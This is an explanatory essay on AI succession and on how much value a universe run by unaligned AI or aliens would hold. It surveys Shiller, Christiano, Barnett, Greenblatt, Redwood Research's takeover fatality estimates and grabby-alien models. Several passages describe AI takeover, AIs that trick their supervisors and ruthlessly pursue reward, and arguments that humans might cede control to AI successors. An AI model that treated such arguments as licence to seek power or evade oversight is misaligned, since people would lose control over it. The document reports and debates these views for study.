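Some people go beyond impartiality between the two galaxies and argue that humanity should hand the future to artificial minds, a position sometimes called AI succession. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should arrange our own extinction once we can create artificial beings whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently. He assumes that artificial minds could share every morally relevant feature of human ones, including consciousness, love and artistic insight, and that their designers could fairly easily leave out human vices and the miseries of ageing.

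Shiller's main argument starts from a principle most people accept: we should not make ourselves slightly better off if future generations would have much worse lives as a result. This is hard to explain as a duty not to harm particular people. If we keep burning coal, different people will meet and have different children, so those who live in the hotter world would not have existed if we had stopped. As long as their lives are worth living, burning coal has not made any of them worse off. Shiller concludes that the wrong must lie in choosing a lower level of well-being for whoever will exist. If so, we should also choose a much higher level when we would give up comparatively little, even if the beings who enjoy it are not human.

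He suggests that each generation could have fewer biological children, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He does not propose killing anyone or overriding the wishes of people now alive. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do. He leaves open whether it is an obligation, and says people might keep a right to have biological children.

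Shiller considers three objections:

- *Human lives are richer for their imperfections.* He answers that designers could give artificial beings whichever imperfections improve a life, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right ones.
- *We could improve humans instead.* He thinks it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch, and humans would still need farmland and a lot of space.
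- *Humans add to the world's diversity.* Artificial beings could be far more varied, he replies, and a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

None of this shows that preferring the human galaxy is wrong when the two are equally good, because Shiller's principle applies only when the successors' future would be much better. But he thinks the preference has no weighty justification, and he compares attachment to our species with favouritism towards one's own sex or race. Someone could accept his whole argument and still use humanity as a tie-breaker. Someone who gives real weight to loyalty to our species will disagree with him about how much better the successors would have to be.

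Shiller's condition that our sacrifice be comparatively small conflicts with Scheffler's view. If the last generation of humans would feel as hopeless as the people in James's novel, the sacrifice could be very large. Shiller sees no reason why they must feel anguish when they have artificial children around them. Nobody knows who is right, and the answer probably depends on whether people come to regard such children as their own.

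But even great unhappiness might not count as a large loss in Shiller's comparison. Suppose that eight billion people each lose the equivalent of twenty good years, or 160 billion in all. Eight billion artificial beings then replace them, and a year of their lives is worth 10% more than a human year. This adds the equivalent of 800 million good years annually, so the gain equals the loss after two centuries and keeps growing. A critic can accept these sums and still say that one generation doesn't have to bear such a loss for beings who would otherwise never exist.

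Shiller suggests that sceptics may take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that we will ever create artificial minds or know that we have done so, that anything could replace what is valuable in us, or that we owe much to future generations. He finds it very reasonable to doubt that we would know, but points out that this doubt does not settle the moral question. In the case of the two galaxies, we set this doubt aside by assumption.

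### The same world reached in different ways

People who recoil from the idea of an artificial civilization replacing humanity may be objecting to the civilization itself or to how it came about. To tell these objections apart, we can imagine different histories that all lead to the same happy artificial civilization in the year 3000.

| What happens to humans | Do people die early? | Does anyone wrong them? |
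|---|---|---|
| Machines kill them all | Yes | Yes |
| A natural pandemic kills them, and blameless machines carry on | Yes | No |
| A government forbids them to have biological children | No | Yes |
| They all freely choose to have artificial children | No | No |

The killing in the first row is a terrible wrong, but it doesn't necessarily make the later civilization bad. Many countries began with conquest and massacre, yet we don't regret that their present inhabitants are happy. So someone can do everything possible to stop a machine takeover and still believe that the world after it might be worth 0.8. The killing is some evidence that the later civilization would be bad, though, because machines that would kill billions for their own ends may also treat one another badly.

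Eight billion early deaths make little difference to total wellbeing when a trillion later lives are also counted. Those deaths matter much more under person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. If existing can't be better for a person than never existing, the happiness of a trillion new artificial beings doesn't make the future better, but the deaths of people already alive still make it worse.

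Those people might also lose much more than a normal lifespan. Johan Gustafsson and Petra Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, point out that Americans aged 30 have about a 0.13% chance of dying in a year. If medicine stopped ageing and that risk stayed the same, life expectancy would be about 770 years. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that if a 30-year-old has more than an 8% chance of benefiting from such a treatment, most of her expected remaining years would come more than a century from now. They don't claim that life extension is likely, but if it is possible, a violent takeover in 2200 could kill people who are alive today.

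In the last row, nobody has a complaint about the transition, so any remaining objection must be to a world without humans. Such a transition would be hard to arrange, because everyone has to make the same choice. If nine in ten people choose artificial children, the rest may see their schools close and have too few people to keep their customs going. They would then have lost something they wanted to keep, even though nobody forced them to do anything. Shiller's small human communities would help only if the artificial majority protected them.

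Such communities might also satisfy most of the partial reasons for wanting a human future. Ten million people could finish the Welsh dictionary, maintain the cathedrals and tell their children about the twentieth century. If that is what we care about, we have reason to want humans to continue somewhere, but little reason to want them to fill the galaxy.

### Species, descent and upbringing

Humanity could also change gradually into something very different without ever being replaced. People might alter their children's genes a little at a time and later move parts of their minds into computers. After ten million years, their descendants could be less like us than a robot raised in a human family would be. The human lineage would have continued by the definition used here, but some people who want a human future may not want this one.

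| Population | Biologically human | Continuous line of descent | Grows up in human culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Earth in a thousand years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Our much-altered descendants in ten million years | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Machines brought up by human parents | No | No | Yes |
| Humans that aliens grow from stored DNA after our extinction | Yes | No | No |

Loyalty to the species is a reason to prefer the humans whom the aliens grow, even if they share none of our languages or memories. Scheffler's argument about traditions is a reason to prefer the machines, who might know our songs and family recipes. Many people would probably feel closer to the machines. If so, they care more about shared history than biology, and an artificial civilization with that history could count as a continuation of ours.

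The preference also weakens as the future gets more distant. Over ten million years, almost everything we recognise could disappear, whether our descendants are biological or artificial. The Welsh scholar has a strong reason to care who is alive in 2200, but it is much harder to see why she should care whether the equally happy inhabitants of a distant star ten million years from now had human ancestors.

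### How people judge human extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people think the end of humanity is much worse than a disaster that nearly ends it. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction worse (correlation 0.51).

The main study adapted a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second difference.

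Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different versions. The control version gave only the three outcomes. In another version, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and in a third it made people sterile instead of killing them. A fourth added an instruction to consider the long-term consequences. In the utopia version, humanity, if any of it survived, went on to a very long future without war, crime or depression. The figures below are the percentages who found extinction uniquely bad, among participants who ranked the outcomes as expected.

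| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people normally focus on the immediate deaths, and that more of them find extinction uniquely bad when they think about the long-term future, especially a wonderful one. But participants in the utopia version were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some of the increase may come from that loss rather than from the lost happiness of the people who would have lived.

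The sterility version is close to the situation in James's novel. If people minded having no successors at all more than anything else, we might expect a large majority to say that the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one. Fewer than half of the British participants said this, and the American figure was not significantly higher than in the control version. That is some evidence against Scheffler's claim about how much later generations matter to us, but he was predicting how people would live in such a world, and participants spent only a few minutes imagining it.

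We can't tell from these results how many people would prefer the human galaxy, because none of the versions specified whether any other minds would exist after humans. The high figures for utopia could equally reflect a wish for a good future or a wish for a human one. A further version could add that happy artificial beings carry on after the last human dies. If people mainly want the future to go well, far fewer of them should find extinction uniquely bad in that version.

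## How much value a universe run by unaligned AI would have

People who feel loyal to humanity can regret a machine takeover even if the machines go on to live well. By an impartial standard, the size of the loss depends on what the machines do with the rest of the universe.

### Sympathy and control

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later commentary on his essay, describes the possibility of an AI that is valuable by its own standards and even by ours. Christiano was mainly asking about our standards, that is, whether we would appreciate what such an AI did with all the other stars and galaxies. He mostly set aside what would happen to people on Earth.

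Christiano distinguished whether an AI can suffer or flourish from whether it has goals that it would be good to fulfil. If it can suffer or flourish, we could wrong it by treating it badly. But a conscious machine that wants to pave the galaxy with car parks could have welfare without having goals worth fulfilling. We should not torture it, but that is no reason to give it control of the galaxy, just as we owe a prisoner humane treatment but not control of the government. Christiano thought the goals matter far more in the long run. He worried that compassionate people would go from arguing that we should care about an AI's welfare to thinking that we should be happy with whatever it chose to do.

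Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants. They admit that a paperclip maker would be a bad successor but doubt that a real AI would want anything so dull. Christiano thought they were comparing AIs to children, and that comparing AIs to corporations would be just as accurate, though he considered neither comparison close to accurate. We might get an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximizing its own strange kind of profit, rather than automated children who make their own strange kind of art. Even as a rough comparison, the corporate one shows how much the optimists take for granted.

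Our sympathy could also mislead us. Developers can train an AI to seem lovable, and a PepsiCo-like system might become better than humans at seeming human, making anyone who doubted it look like a monster. Christiano also recognised the opposite danger, that people can be cruel to creatures that deserve compassion.

### The ten per cent test

Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. The 10% is part of his definition, not a forecast of how dangerous AI is.

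The definition sets a high bar. Suppose an aligned AI would lead to a future worth 0.6 on the value scale, and extinction would leave an empty universe worth 0. The gamble is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so a good successor has to produce more than nine-tenths of the value we would get from an aligned AI. The bar is higher still if aliens would make good use of the same stars after our extinction.

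When Christiano forced himself to guess, he estimated that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would make up for about 25% of the expected value we lose by building one. He added that more thought might move the figure to zero or to more than 90%. An average of 25% is far below the bar, but some unaligned AIs could still clear it. If one in four were as good as an aligned AI and the rest were worthless, the average would be 25%, and it would be extremely useful to know which ones were good. Christiano's best guess was that which unaligned AIs are good was the highest-impact question in moral philosophy at the time, partly because we can't put it off until after we build the AI.

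### Trading places with aliens

His argument that good successors exist begins with the golden rule. He would be reluctant to see the people of Earth cheat the people of Alpha Centauri, for much the same reasons he would not want one country to cheat another. Our position towards an unaligned AI may be similar. We got here first, so we can keep it from existing, but if alignment is hard, doing so may mean a serious risk of extinction. A good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand over control, as it would hope others would in its place.

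This argument is persuasive to the extent that the AI's position mirrors ours. Christiano thought it would be extremely compelling if the AI came from the same distribution of possible civilizations as we did, so that the process that produced us could equally well have produced it. We could then imagine choosing a rule for everyone before learning which civilization was ours. He accepted that any real AI would almost certainly differ from us.

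One difference between humans and unaligned AIs may be niceness. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith observes that a nice person who woke up in an alien civilization would not kill everyone there, even if she was strong enough to get away with it and the aliens wanted different things. Yudkowsky thinks such restraint is peculiar to humans, or at most to evolved creatures, and that AIs won't have it by default in any form we would like. If he is right, following the golden rule would mean showing an AI consideration that it would not have shown us.

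Christiano therefore described a strategy, which he called implausible, for creating an AI that would have come about in the way we did:

1. Simulate the Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces intelligent beings with a civilization.
2. Test whether they would themselves give control to a simulated civilization rather than risk extinction.
3. If they pass, show them the real world shortly before they reach our own stage of development, and let them take over.

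The strategy makes sense only if the simulated people would be safer than we are. Christiano thought they would be, because people who ran on computers could survive an ecological disaster and think about as fast as any AI they built. If every civilization followed the strategy, they would all in effect swap worlds, which seems much better than each taking a 10% chance of extinction. The test in the second step keeps selfish civilizations from holding on to their own world and gaining another. If only one civilization in ten passes, the search has to simulate ten times as many.

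He thought that even people who care only about the direct effects of their choices have a reason to cooperate, because we can't rule out that we are the simulated civilization and that somebody is testing us. If so, we get out of the simulation by being willing to create aliens and trust them, though we could lose a lot by doing this if we aren't in a simulation.

Readers raised practical problems in the comments. A perfect simulation has to fit inside our computers, along with any simulations its inhabitants run, so we could only hand control to civilizations smaller than our own. To avoid this, we would have to predict whether the aliens would pass the test from a simulation that takes less computing power, and one reader thought this might be about as hard as alignment. We would also have to reject aliens who were willing to give their world to anyone, because trusting them would mean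 trusting whomever they chose.

Christiano admitted that the idea was insane and hopelessly impractical as a way to build an AI. It still suggests that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, since it would be odd if the value of a civilization depended on whether it evolved in a computer. He had a weak intuition that other details, such as making the simulated planets 10% smaller, wouldn't matter much either. He didn't claim to know how far the argument extends from an evolved civilization towards a system that a company has trained to answer emails. He remained strongly in favour of alignment, because people with an aligned AI can take their time and still choose a different successor later.

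### Whether a good successor is simply an aligned one

One reader objected that Christiano had only renamed alignment. The reader argued that if we would gladly hand the universe to the simulated civilization, it must be because we expect its values to resemble ours, and it hardly matters whether a programmer or evolution produced those values.

Another reader replied that Christiano used "aligned" in a narrow sense, to mean that an AI is trying to do what someone wants. An AI that buys a woman apples because it thinks she likes them is aligned with her even if she prefers oranges. The simulated civilization isn't trying to do what we want. It has its own aims, and we might be glad to see it achieve them.

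The objector accepted that this removed the confusion, but still thought that an AI's moral worth depends on what it does. That seems right, and Christiano could agree. A good successor needs aims that we would approve of after enough thought, even if we don't want the same things for ourselves, as with the salt patterns of the tidal-pool beings. But the distinction matters to anyone building an AI, because making a machine that obeys us is a different task from making one whose independent choices we would welcome, and either might turn out to be easier.

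### Barnett's case for indifference

Total utilitarians don't care whose welfare they are adding up, so they may have less reason than most people to fear unaligned AI. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that from their point of view, alignment work may be approximately neutral. His argument has four premises:

1. Total utilitarianism gives no special weight to human welfare or human preferences.
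2. AIs will probably get what they want whether or not they want what we want.
3. Unaligned AIs are about as likely as aligned ones to be conscious.
4. Unaligned AIs are about as likely as humans with aligned AIs to fill the universe with happy minds.

The first premise follows from the definition of the theory. Barnett offers the second as a reason to be indifferent at first, and we should give up that indifference if either of the other two premises is false.

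He gives several reasons for the third. Humans and octopuses are both widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it probably isn't rare. Leading theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, which a computer could copy. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a mental state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many different processes at once. Developers will also probably train aligned and unaligned AIs in similar ways, so it is unclear why only the aligned ones would be conscious.

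An AI with a pointless goal could still enjoy achieving it. As Barnett points out, wanting a luxury wristwatch is no nobler than wanting a paperclip, but a man who gets the watch he has longed for may feel real pleasure. Barnett also argues that even if we are less sure that machines are conscious than that humans are, the machines could be more conscious than we are. Suppose we are certain that humans are conscious and 70% confident that the machines are. If conscious machines got twice as much welfare as humans from the same resources, their expected welfare would be 1.4 times the human total.

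The fourth premise rests on an unflattering view of humanity. Few people are total utilitarians. Birth rates are falling, and people usually create other conscious creatures for some further purpose, such as food. Most people would rather keep a natural forest than replace it with a data centre full of happy minds. Barnett expects that people with aligned AIs would mostly spend their wealth on themselves and their families. The number of conscious machines would then depend mainly on whether they were cheaper to run than unconscious ones, and the relative cost would be much the same whether humans or AIs were in charge. AIs that learned from human writing would also pick up our moral concepts, and might take the utilitarian ones more seriously than we do.

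Barnett still thinks alignment is worth working on, and he thinks the better reason is that it clearly benefits people who are already alive. But he doesn't think this justifies delaying AI for long, because people alive now would miss AI's benefits.

### Starting from the values we have

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that it would be very strange if unaligned AIs, whose values we don't know, served utilitarian ends better than humans, some of whom we know to be utilitarians. In his simple model, our moral concepts allow a million different sets of values. Humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours, and gives each equal weight, so your values get a weight of one in a thousand in a human future.

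Now suppose that an unaligned AI holds *S* of the million sets, drawn at random. The chance that yours is among them is *S*/1,000,000, and if it is, it receives a weight of 1/*S*. The expected weight is the product of these, which is one in a million whatever *S* is. Your values get a thousand times as much weight in the human future, even though most people don't share them.

Shah's model assumes that the AI's values are unrelated to ours, apart from using the same concepts. Suppose instead that training on human data has a 50% chance of giving the AI the same thousand sets of values as humanity, and that otherwise it gets a random selection. Your values would then have an expected weight of about one in two thousand, half what they would have under human control. So the model gives a good reason to prefer human control, but we can't tell from it whether we would otherwise lose almost all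 of the value or about half.

Barnett asked whether Shah was as afraid of the next generation as of unaligned AI. Future humans will share our moral concepts, but we don't know their values either, and hardly anyone was a utilitarian five hundred or a thousand years ago. Shah answered that he would be sorry if his descendants believed in glory through war and slavery. But he expected to have more in common with them than with an unaligned AI, because some values help human cultures survive but may not help an AI. He also thought people might soon be able to choose their descendants' values more deliberately. Barnett replied that genetic engineering, uploading and immigration by friendly aliens would all change the world's values drastically, and that an impartial utilitarian need not regret any of them.

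### Value as an aim and value as a by-product

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought Barnett had focused on the wrong source of value. He expects nearly all the value in the future to come from people or AIs who are trying to create it, rather than as a side effect of economic activity. A computer designed to run wonderful lives might produce vastly more value than one that manages a warehouse and incidentally has feelings about its work.

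If Greenblatt is right, it doesn't matter much that most people are selfish. Most AIs might be selfish too, so the important comparison is between the altruistic minorities of humans and AIs. In a human future, the altruists might also get more than their share of the computing power. Greenblatt imagines that 10% of people, weighted by wealth, want to use vast amounts of computation to do good, while the other 90% compete for status. The status seekers bid up the price of land on Earth and the prettiest stars, so the altruists can buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply.

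The table shows how much the scores depend on the value of by-products, assuming that humans devote a tenth of their resources to creating good lives and unaligned AIs devote none. A future in which all resources went to creating good lives would score 1.

| Value of ordinary activity, compared with deliberate creation of good lives | Human future | AI future | AI future as a share of the human one |
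|---|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth | 0.109 | 0.01 | 9% |
| One-tenth | 0.19 | 0.1 | 53% |
| One-half | 0.55 | 0.5 | 91% |

Greenblatt's position is close to the first row. Barnett would reject the assumption that AIs devote nothing to good lives. If AIs also devoted a tenth, the two futures would be equal in every row. But two civilizations can both try to create good experiences and disagree about which ones are good. Greenblatt thinks an AI with a different idea of the good could easily produce a hundredth of the value from the same computer, judged by his values.

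Barnett replied that selfish pleasure is not a by-product in this sense, because an AI that gives itself an extremely intense experience has aimed at that experience. A utilitarian, he argued, should value it as highly as one that the AI gives to someone else. He added that alignment might make a small number of humans very rich, whereas a takeover might produce a far larger population of AIs, each with less wealth, and that a utilitarian could prefer the larger population.

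Greenblatt answered that selfish beings have no particular reason to create many others, so ten billion humans living in luxury would use the universe very inefficiently, and selfish AIs might do no better. He also suspected that current training methods will produce AIs that want to bring about certain outcomes in the world rather than have certain experiences. For instance, an AI that wanted to prove theorems would fill its computers with proofs and might create no pleasure.

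Christiano took a similar view in the comments on his own essay. If an AI wants to make a certain object, and the object turns out to be conscious and have good experiences, the total value would probably still be too small to matter, because nobody was trying to make it large. This seems the most persuasive point against Barnett. Beets contained some sugar before anyone grew them for it, but breeding them for sugar raised the amount several times over. This argument supports human control only if some humans will try to create good lives on a large scale. Greenblatt noted that if Barnett were right about how little of this humans would do, we should be campaigning to hand most resources to a carefully designed AI successor with moral views that nearly everyone could accept.

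By-products could also be bad. One reader of Christiano's essay observed that pain probably evolved because it is an efficient way to control behaviour. A superintelligence that needed billions of robot workers might make them capable of pain for the same reason, and would have no motive to spare them. Greenblatt expects side effects to become less important as technology improves. For example, the cheapest way to make meat will probably not involve animals. But better technology would not help the robots if pain were the most efficient way to control them.

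### Putting percentages on the loss

Before Barnett wrote his essay, he and Greenblatt argued about the same question on the Effective Altruism Forum and eventually gave figures. Greenblatt compared each future to one in which humans keep control, while Barnett compared his to one in which somebody builds an aligned AI tomorrow.

| Future | Greenblatt | Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control, or build aligned AI tomorrow | 100% | 100% |
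| Humans build aligned AI in 100 years | – | 50% |
| Aliens get the universe | 50–90% | – |
| AI takes over, or humans build unaligned AI tomorrow | 10–30% | 15% |
| Humans build unaligned AI in 100 years | – | 25% |

After a long argument, Greenblatt and Barnett found they had nearly the same figure for unaligned AI in the near future. Greenblatt wondered whether they had misunderstood each other. He had thought Barnett believed an AI takeover would lose little of value, while Barnett had thought Greenblatt believed it would lose almost everything.

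Greenblatt and Barnett agree less than they seem to, because they were measuring different things. Greenblatt was thinking about how well someone would use the universe's resources. Barnett said he cares less about humanity as a species than about people alive now, their relationships and communities, their present values, and the existence of minds with good lives. Much of what he cares about will be gone in a century, so he halved the value of an aligned AI that arrives then.

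It also explains how he could later write that alignment is roughly neutral for total utilitarians. They would give aligned and unaligned AI about the same score, so his 15% must largely reflect things he values apart from total welfare. His figures fit this reading. He values an unaligned AI about a seventh as much as an aligned one if it arrives tomorrow, but half as much if it arrives in a century, when the people he cares about most will have died anyway.

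Neither Barnett nor Greenblatt claimed much precision. Barnett said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers, and Greenblatt had spent perhaps a day on the question. Greenblatt also guessed that the people whose judgement he would trust had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it.

Even rough figures can matter to a decision, though. Suppose a future under human control has an expected value of 0.5 on the value scale. By Greenblatt's 10–30% estimate, a universe run by AI would then have a value between 0.05 and 0.15. The two policies in the opening example tie when *r* is 0.1, which is inside this range. So if losing control always meant an AI takeover, we couldn't tell from the estimate which policy to choose.

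### Why AIs might do worse than aliens

Barnett thought it bizarre to trust aliens more than AIs, because companies train AIs on an enormous amount of human writing and try to give them decent values, while aliens have no connection to human values. He suspected that Greenblatt and others were biased in favour of creatures that evolved.

Greenblatt denied that he was partial to humans. He compared three societies. The first consists of humans much like us. The second is the same, except that its members' genes make them ultimately care only about the number of paperclips. The third consists of beings utterly unlike humans who have something similar to our concepts of pain, altruism and careful moral thought. Greenblatt would be almost equally happy for the first or the third to inherit the universe, and quite unhappy if the second did.

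His higher figure for aliens comes partly from the golden rule. Aliens are in roughly the same position as we are, so he thinks we should be fairly content to swap places with them. He also gives less weight to values he holds only because of accidents of human evolution, so it worries him less that different accidents shaped the aliens' values. He thinks both reasons apply less well to AIs.

Training on human data would close the gap if it gave AIs our values, but it might give them only our concepts. A swindler, for example, understands honesty and uses that understanding to cheat. Barnett accepts that an AI could learn human concepts without human preferences. He doubts only that its goals would be as strange as making paperclips.

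Researchers disagree about how far training determines what an AI will want when it has far more power. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* discusses a book that argues for the pessimistic answer. In the book's argument, an AI might follow instructions while it has few options, but later prefer to replace people with puppets that are easier to please. No reward in training could have discouraged this, because replacing people was never an option there. The essay accepts that the argument is partly right but denies that it justifies the book's confidence. The puppet scenario is a problem for Barnett's premise about human data, since an AI could learn from us to value satisfied customers and then manufacture them. But it doesn't show that such an outcome is likely. Humans also face choices that neither evolution nor their parents prepared them for, and many still behave decently.

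Greenblatt was more worried about what happens after an AI has read its human data. He described a future AI that spends the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality web text and text written by other AIs. (At one word or part of a word per second, AIs at the time of the exchange had already processed up to three million years of text.) Its developers then reward it for results, which favours versions that carefully trick their supervisors and ruthlessly pursue reward. He said this scenario was somewhat worse than what he actually expected to happen.

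Barnett answered that evolution and culture reward deception too. What people say they would do as dictator of the world often differs from what they would actually do. This is a fair reply about deception, because people deceive each other for good ends as well as bad ones. But Greenblatt's main worry was the ruthless pursuit of reward. A politician who lies to win an election may still want to build hospitals, while an AI that wants only high scores would use a galaxy only to secure more high scores.

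The two also disagreed about what we would learn from a takeover. Greenblatt's 10–30% applies to AIs that have seized power, and he regards the seizure as strong evidence that their makers failed to give them good values. Suppose 80% of powerful AIs are decent and would produce a future 80% as good as a human one, while the other 20% are ruthless and would produce a future 10% as good. The average future would be 66% as good as a human one. But if the decent AIs have a 5% chance of seizing power and the ruthless ones have a 50% chance, then about 71% of takeovers are by ruthless AIs, and the average future after a takeover is 30% as good as a human one.

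Barnett didn't think takeover was strong evidence about the AIs' characters. He also found the word unclear, and asked whether Europe had taken over the world in the age of empire. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he predicts that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade with us. Decent AIs could become rich this way as easily as ruthless ones, so we could infer much less about AIs' characters from their owning most of the galaxy.

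In the exchange, Greenblatt used "takeover" to mean a coup or revolution by AIs, and gave it about a 25% chance. Elsewhere he also counts cases where misaligned AIs gain most of the world's power by entirely legal means. His low figure is easier to defend for coups than for these peaceful cases.

An AI that seized power might still spare people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. Many people might survive because the AI cared about them slightly, or because some other power, such as aliens it might meet, would offer it something in return for keeping them alive. Their survival would matter enormously to them but would have little bearing on how valuable the rest of the universe was. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might leave humans a billionth or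 a trillionth of all resources, which could support an extremely large population of digital people while the AI used the rest for its own goals.

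## What aliens or later species would do with the universe if humans died out

Most stars will burn for billions of years, so another civilization might use them if every human and intelligent machine on Earth disappeared. Another species could evolve on Earth and build that civilization, or aliens could spread into the region that humans would have settled. In a 2023 comment quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, MacAskill wrote that one could reasonably give each possibility a 90% probability and expect the aliens to do about as well as we would. If the two are independent, these estimates imply a 99% chance that someone would take our place, and extinction may do little harm to the very long-run future.

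If another intelligent species later arose on Earth, the extinction would not, strictly speaking, have been total. But nobody could know this when the last intelligent being died, so anyone deciding how hard to work at preventing the extinction has to average over futures with and without successors.

### A second civilization on Earth

Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left on Earth, as Hanson, Martin and colleagues note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). That is roughly twice as long as fish have existed. Whether it is enough time for the animals that outlive us to evolve into a species that can build rockets depends on how difficult that evolution is.

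Suppose such species arise randomly at a steady average rate. If the average wait is 100 million years, a second civilization is practically certain. If it is a billion years, the chance is 67%, and if it is ten billion, the chance is only 10%. Our own existence is little evidence for any of these waits over the others, because nobody would be asking the question on a planet where intelligence had failed to evolve. The chance also depends on what causes our extinction. A virus that infects only humans would leave apes and crows, while an asteroid big enough to boil the oceans would leave microbes at best.

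The essayist Brian Tomasik wrote in 2015 that a replacement species might be more compassionate than we are if it resembled bonobos, and much less so if it resembled chimpanzees or killer whales. On balance he expected it to be worse, because humans care a lot about compassion and a species picked at random probably cares more about something else. Simon Knutsson suggested that a species has to learn to cooperate before it can reach the stars, so any that did would be fairly peaceful. Tomasik replied that a dictatorship can also keep the peace, and so can fierce loyalty to a group that treats outsiders badly.

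A later species from Earth would have one advantage over aliens. Mammals and birds already care for their young and almost certainly feel pain, so their descendants would probably start with some motives we recognise.

### Aliens that expand

Hanson and his co-authors divide aliens into two kinds. Loud aliens expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. Quiet aliens fail to do at least one of these things, so they would leave most of our stars unused. Their model covers loud aliens, also called "grabby", and takes three inputs.

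| Input | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| How often expanding civilizations begin | Our own date, taken as a typical one |
| How fast they expand | We see none in the sky |
| How steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time | The timing of major steps in Earth's history |

The third input comes from a model that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. In it, life has to pass several hard steps, each of which would on average take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*<sup>n</sup>. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of completing them.

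Hanson and colleagues estimate *n*, the number of hard steps, from the fact that on the rare planets where life passes every hard step in time, the steps and the time left over all have the same average length. The Earth's habitable window is about 5.4 billion years. If the average length is the 1.1 billion years remaining, there were about four steps, and if it is the 0.4 billion years life took to appear, there were about twelve. After some corrections, they use six as a middle figure and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.

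Humans seem to have appeared oddly early. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so their planets should produce nearly all the advanced life that ever exists. Hanson and his co-authors calculate that more than 99% of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

One explanation for why humans appeared so early in the universe's history is that there was a deadline. If expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, nobody can evolve later in an untouched region, so everyone who sees an empty sky must have arrived early. The date we appeared is evidence about these civilizations even if our descendants never leave the solar system, provided they had some chance of expanding. The empty sky also suggests that these civilizations expand quickly, because we would see slow ones as large patches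 in the sky. Civilizations that expand at close to the speed of light arrive soon after they first become visible, so few observers see them coming.

On these assumptions, expanding civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will eventually hold between a hundred thousand and thirty million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If humanity never expanded, the aliens would also have to cross the distance our descendants would have covered, so they would take at least about twice as long to reach Earth. A second species from Earth might well start expanding before they arrived.

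### The case that nobody is out there

At Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where all the aliens were. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that explanations such as civilizations hiding, or destroying themselves before they can travel, would have to hold for almost every civilization. Even if 99% destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% could still be numerous enough for us to notice.

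Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that seeing no sign of other civilizations isn't surprising once we account for our uncertainty. To estimate how many civilizations there are, we have to multiply several factors, some of which are uncertain by many powers of ten, and using a single best guess for each hides that uncertainty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the galaxy contains a thousand civilizations, and otherwise we are alone in it. The expected number is about a hundred, which makes the silence seem astonishing, even though there is a 90% chance that we are alone. They conclude that we may well be alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe, and that the silence is then no reason to think that civilizations like ours usually die young.

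Someone could accept this and still be persuaded by the deadline argument, which uses the date we appeared as extra evidence. So the disagreement depends on whether that date needs explaining. It may not, if planets around small stars are poorly suited to life. The star's flares could strip a planet's atmosphere, for example, or its gravity could keep one side of the planet in permanent daylight. Hanson and his co-authors reply that this assumes advanced life must follow a path much like the Earth's, and that planets covered in ocean would avoid most of these problems. They may be right, but the Earth's path is the only one we know has worked. Ord, answering MacAskill in 2023, still thought it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we could ever affect, though he considered aliens quite plausible.

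### Whether humanity's existence makes much difference

Riché (2025), in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, asks what follows for people who want to improve the far future. The series sets out three hypotheses:

- *Civ-Saturation*: other civilizations will eventually take most of the resources that humanity would have used, whether or not humanity spreads into space.
- *Civ-Similarity*: they would produce about as much value from each unit of resources as humanity would.
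- *Existence Neutrality*: both are true, so it matters much less whether humanity spreads into space than how good its civilization is if it does.

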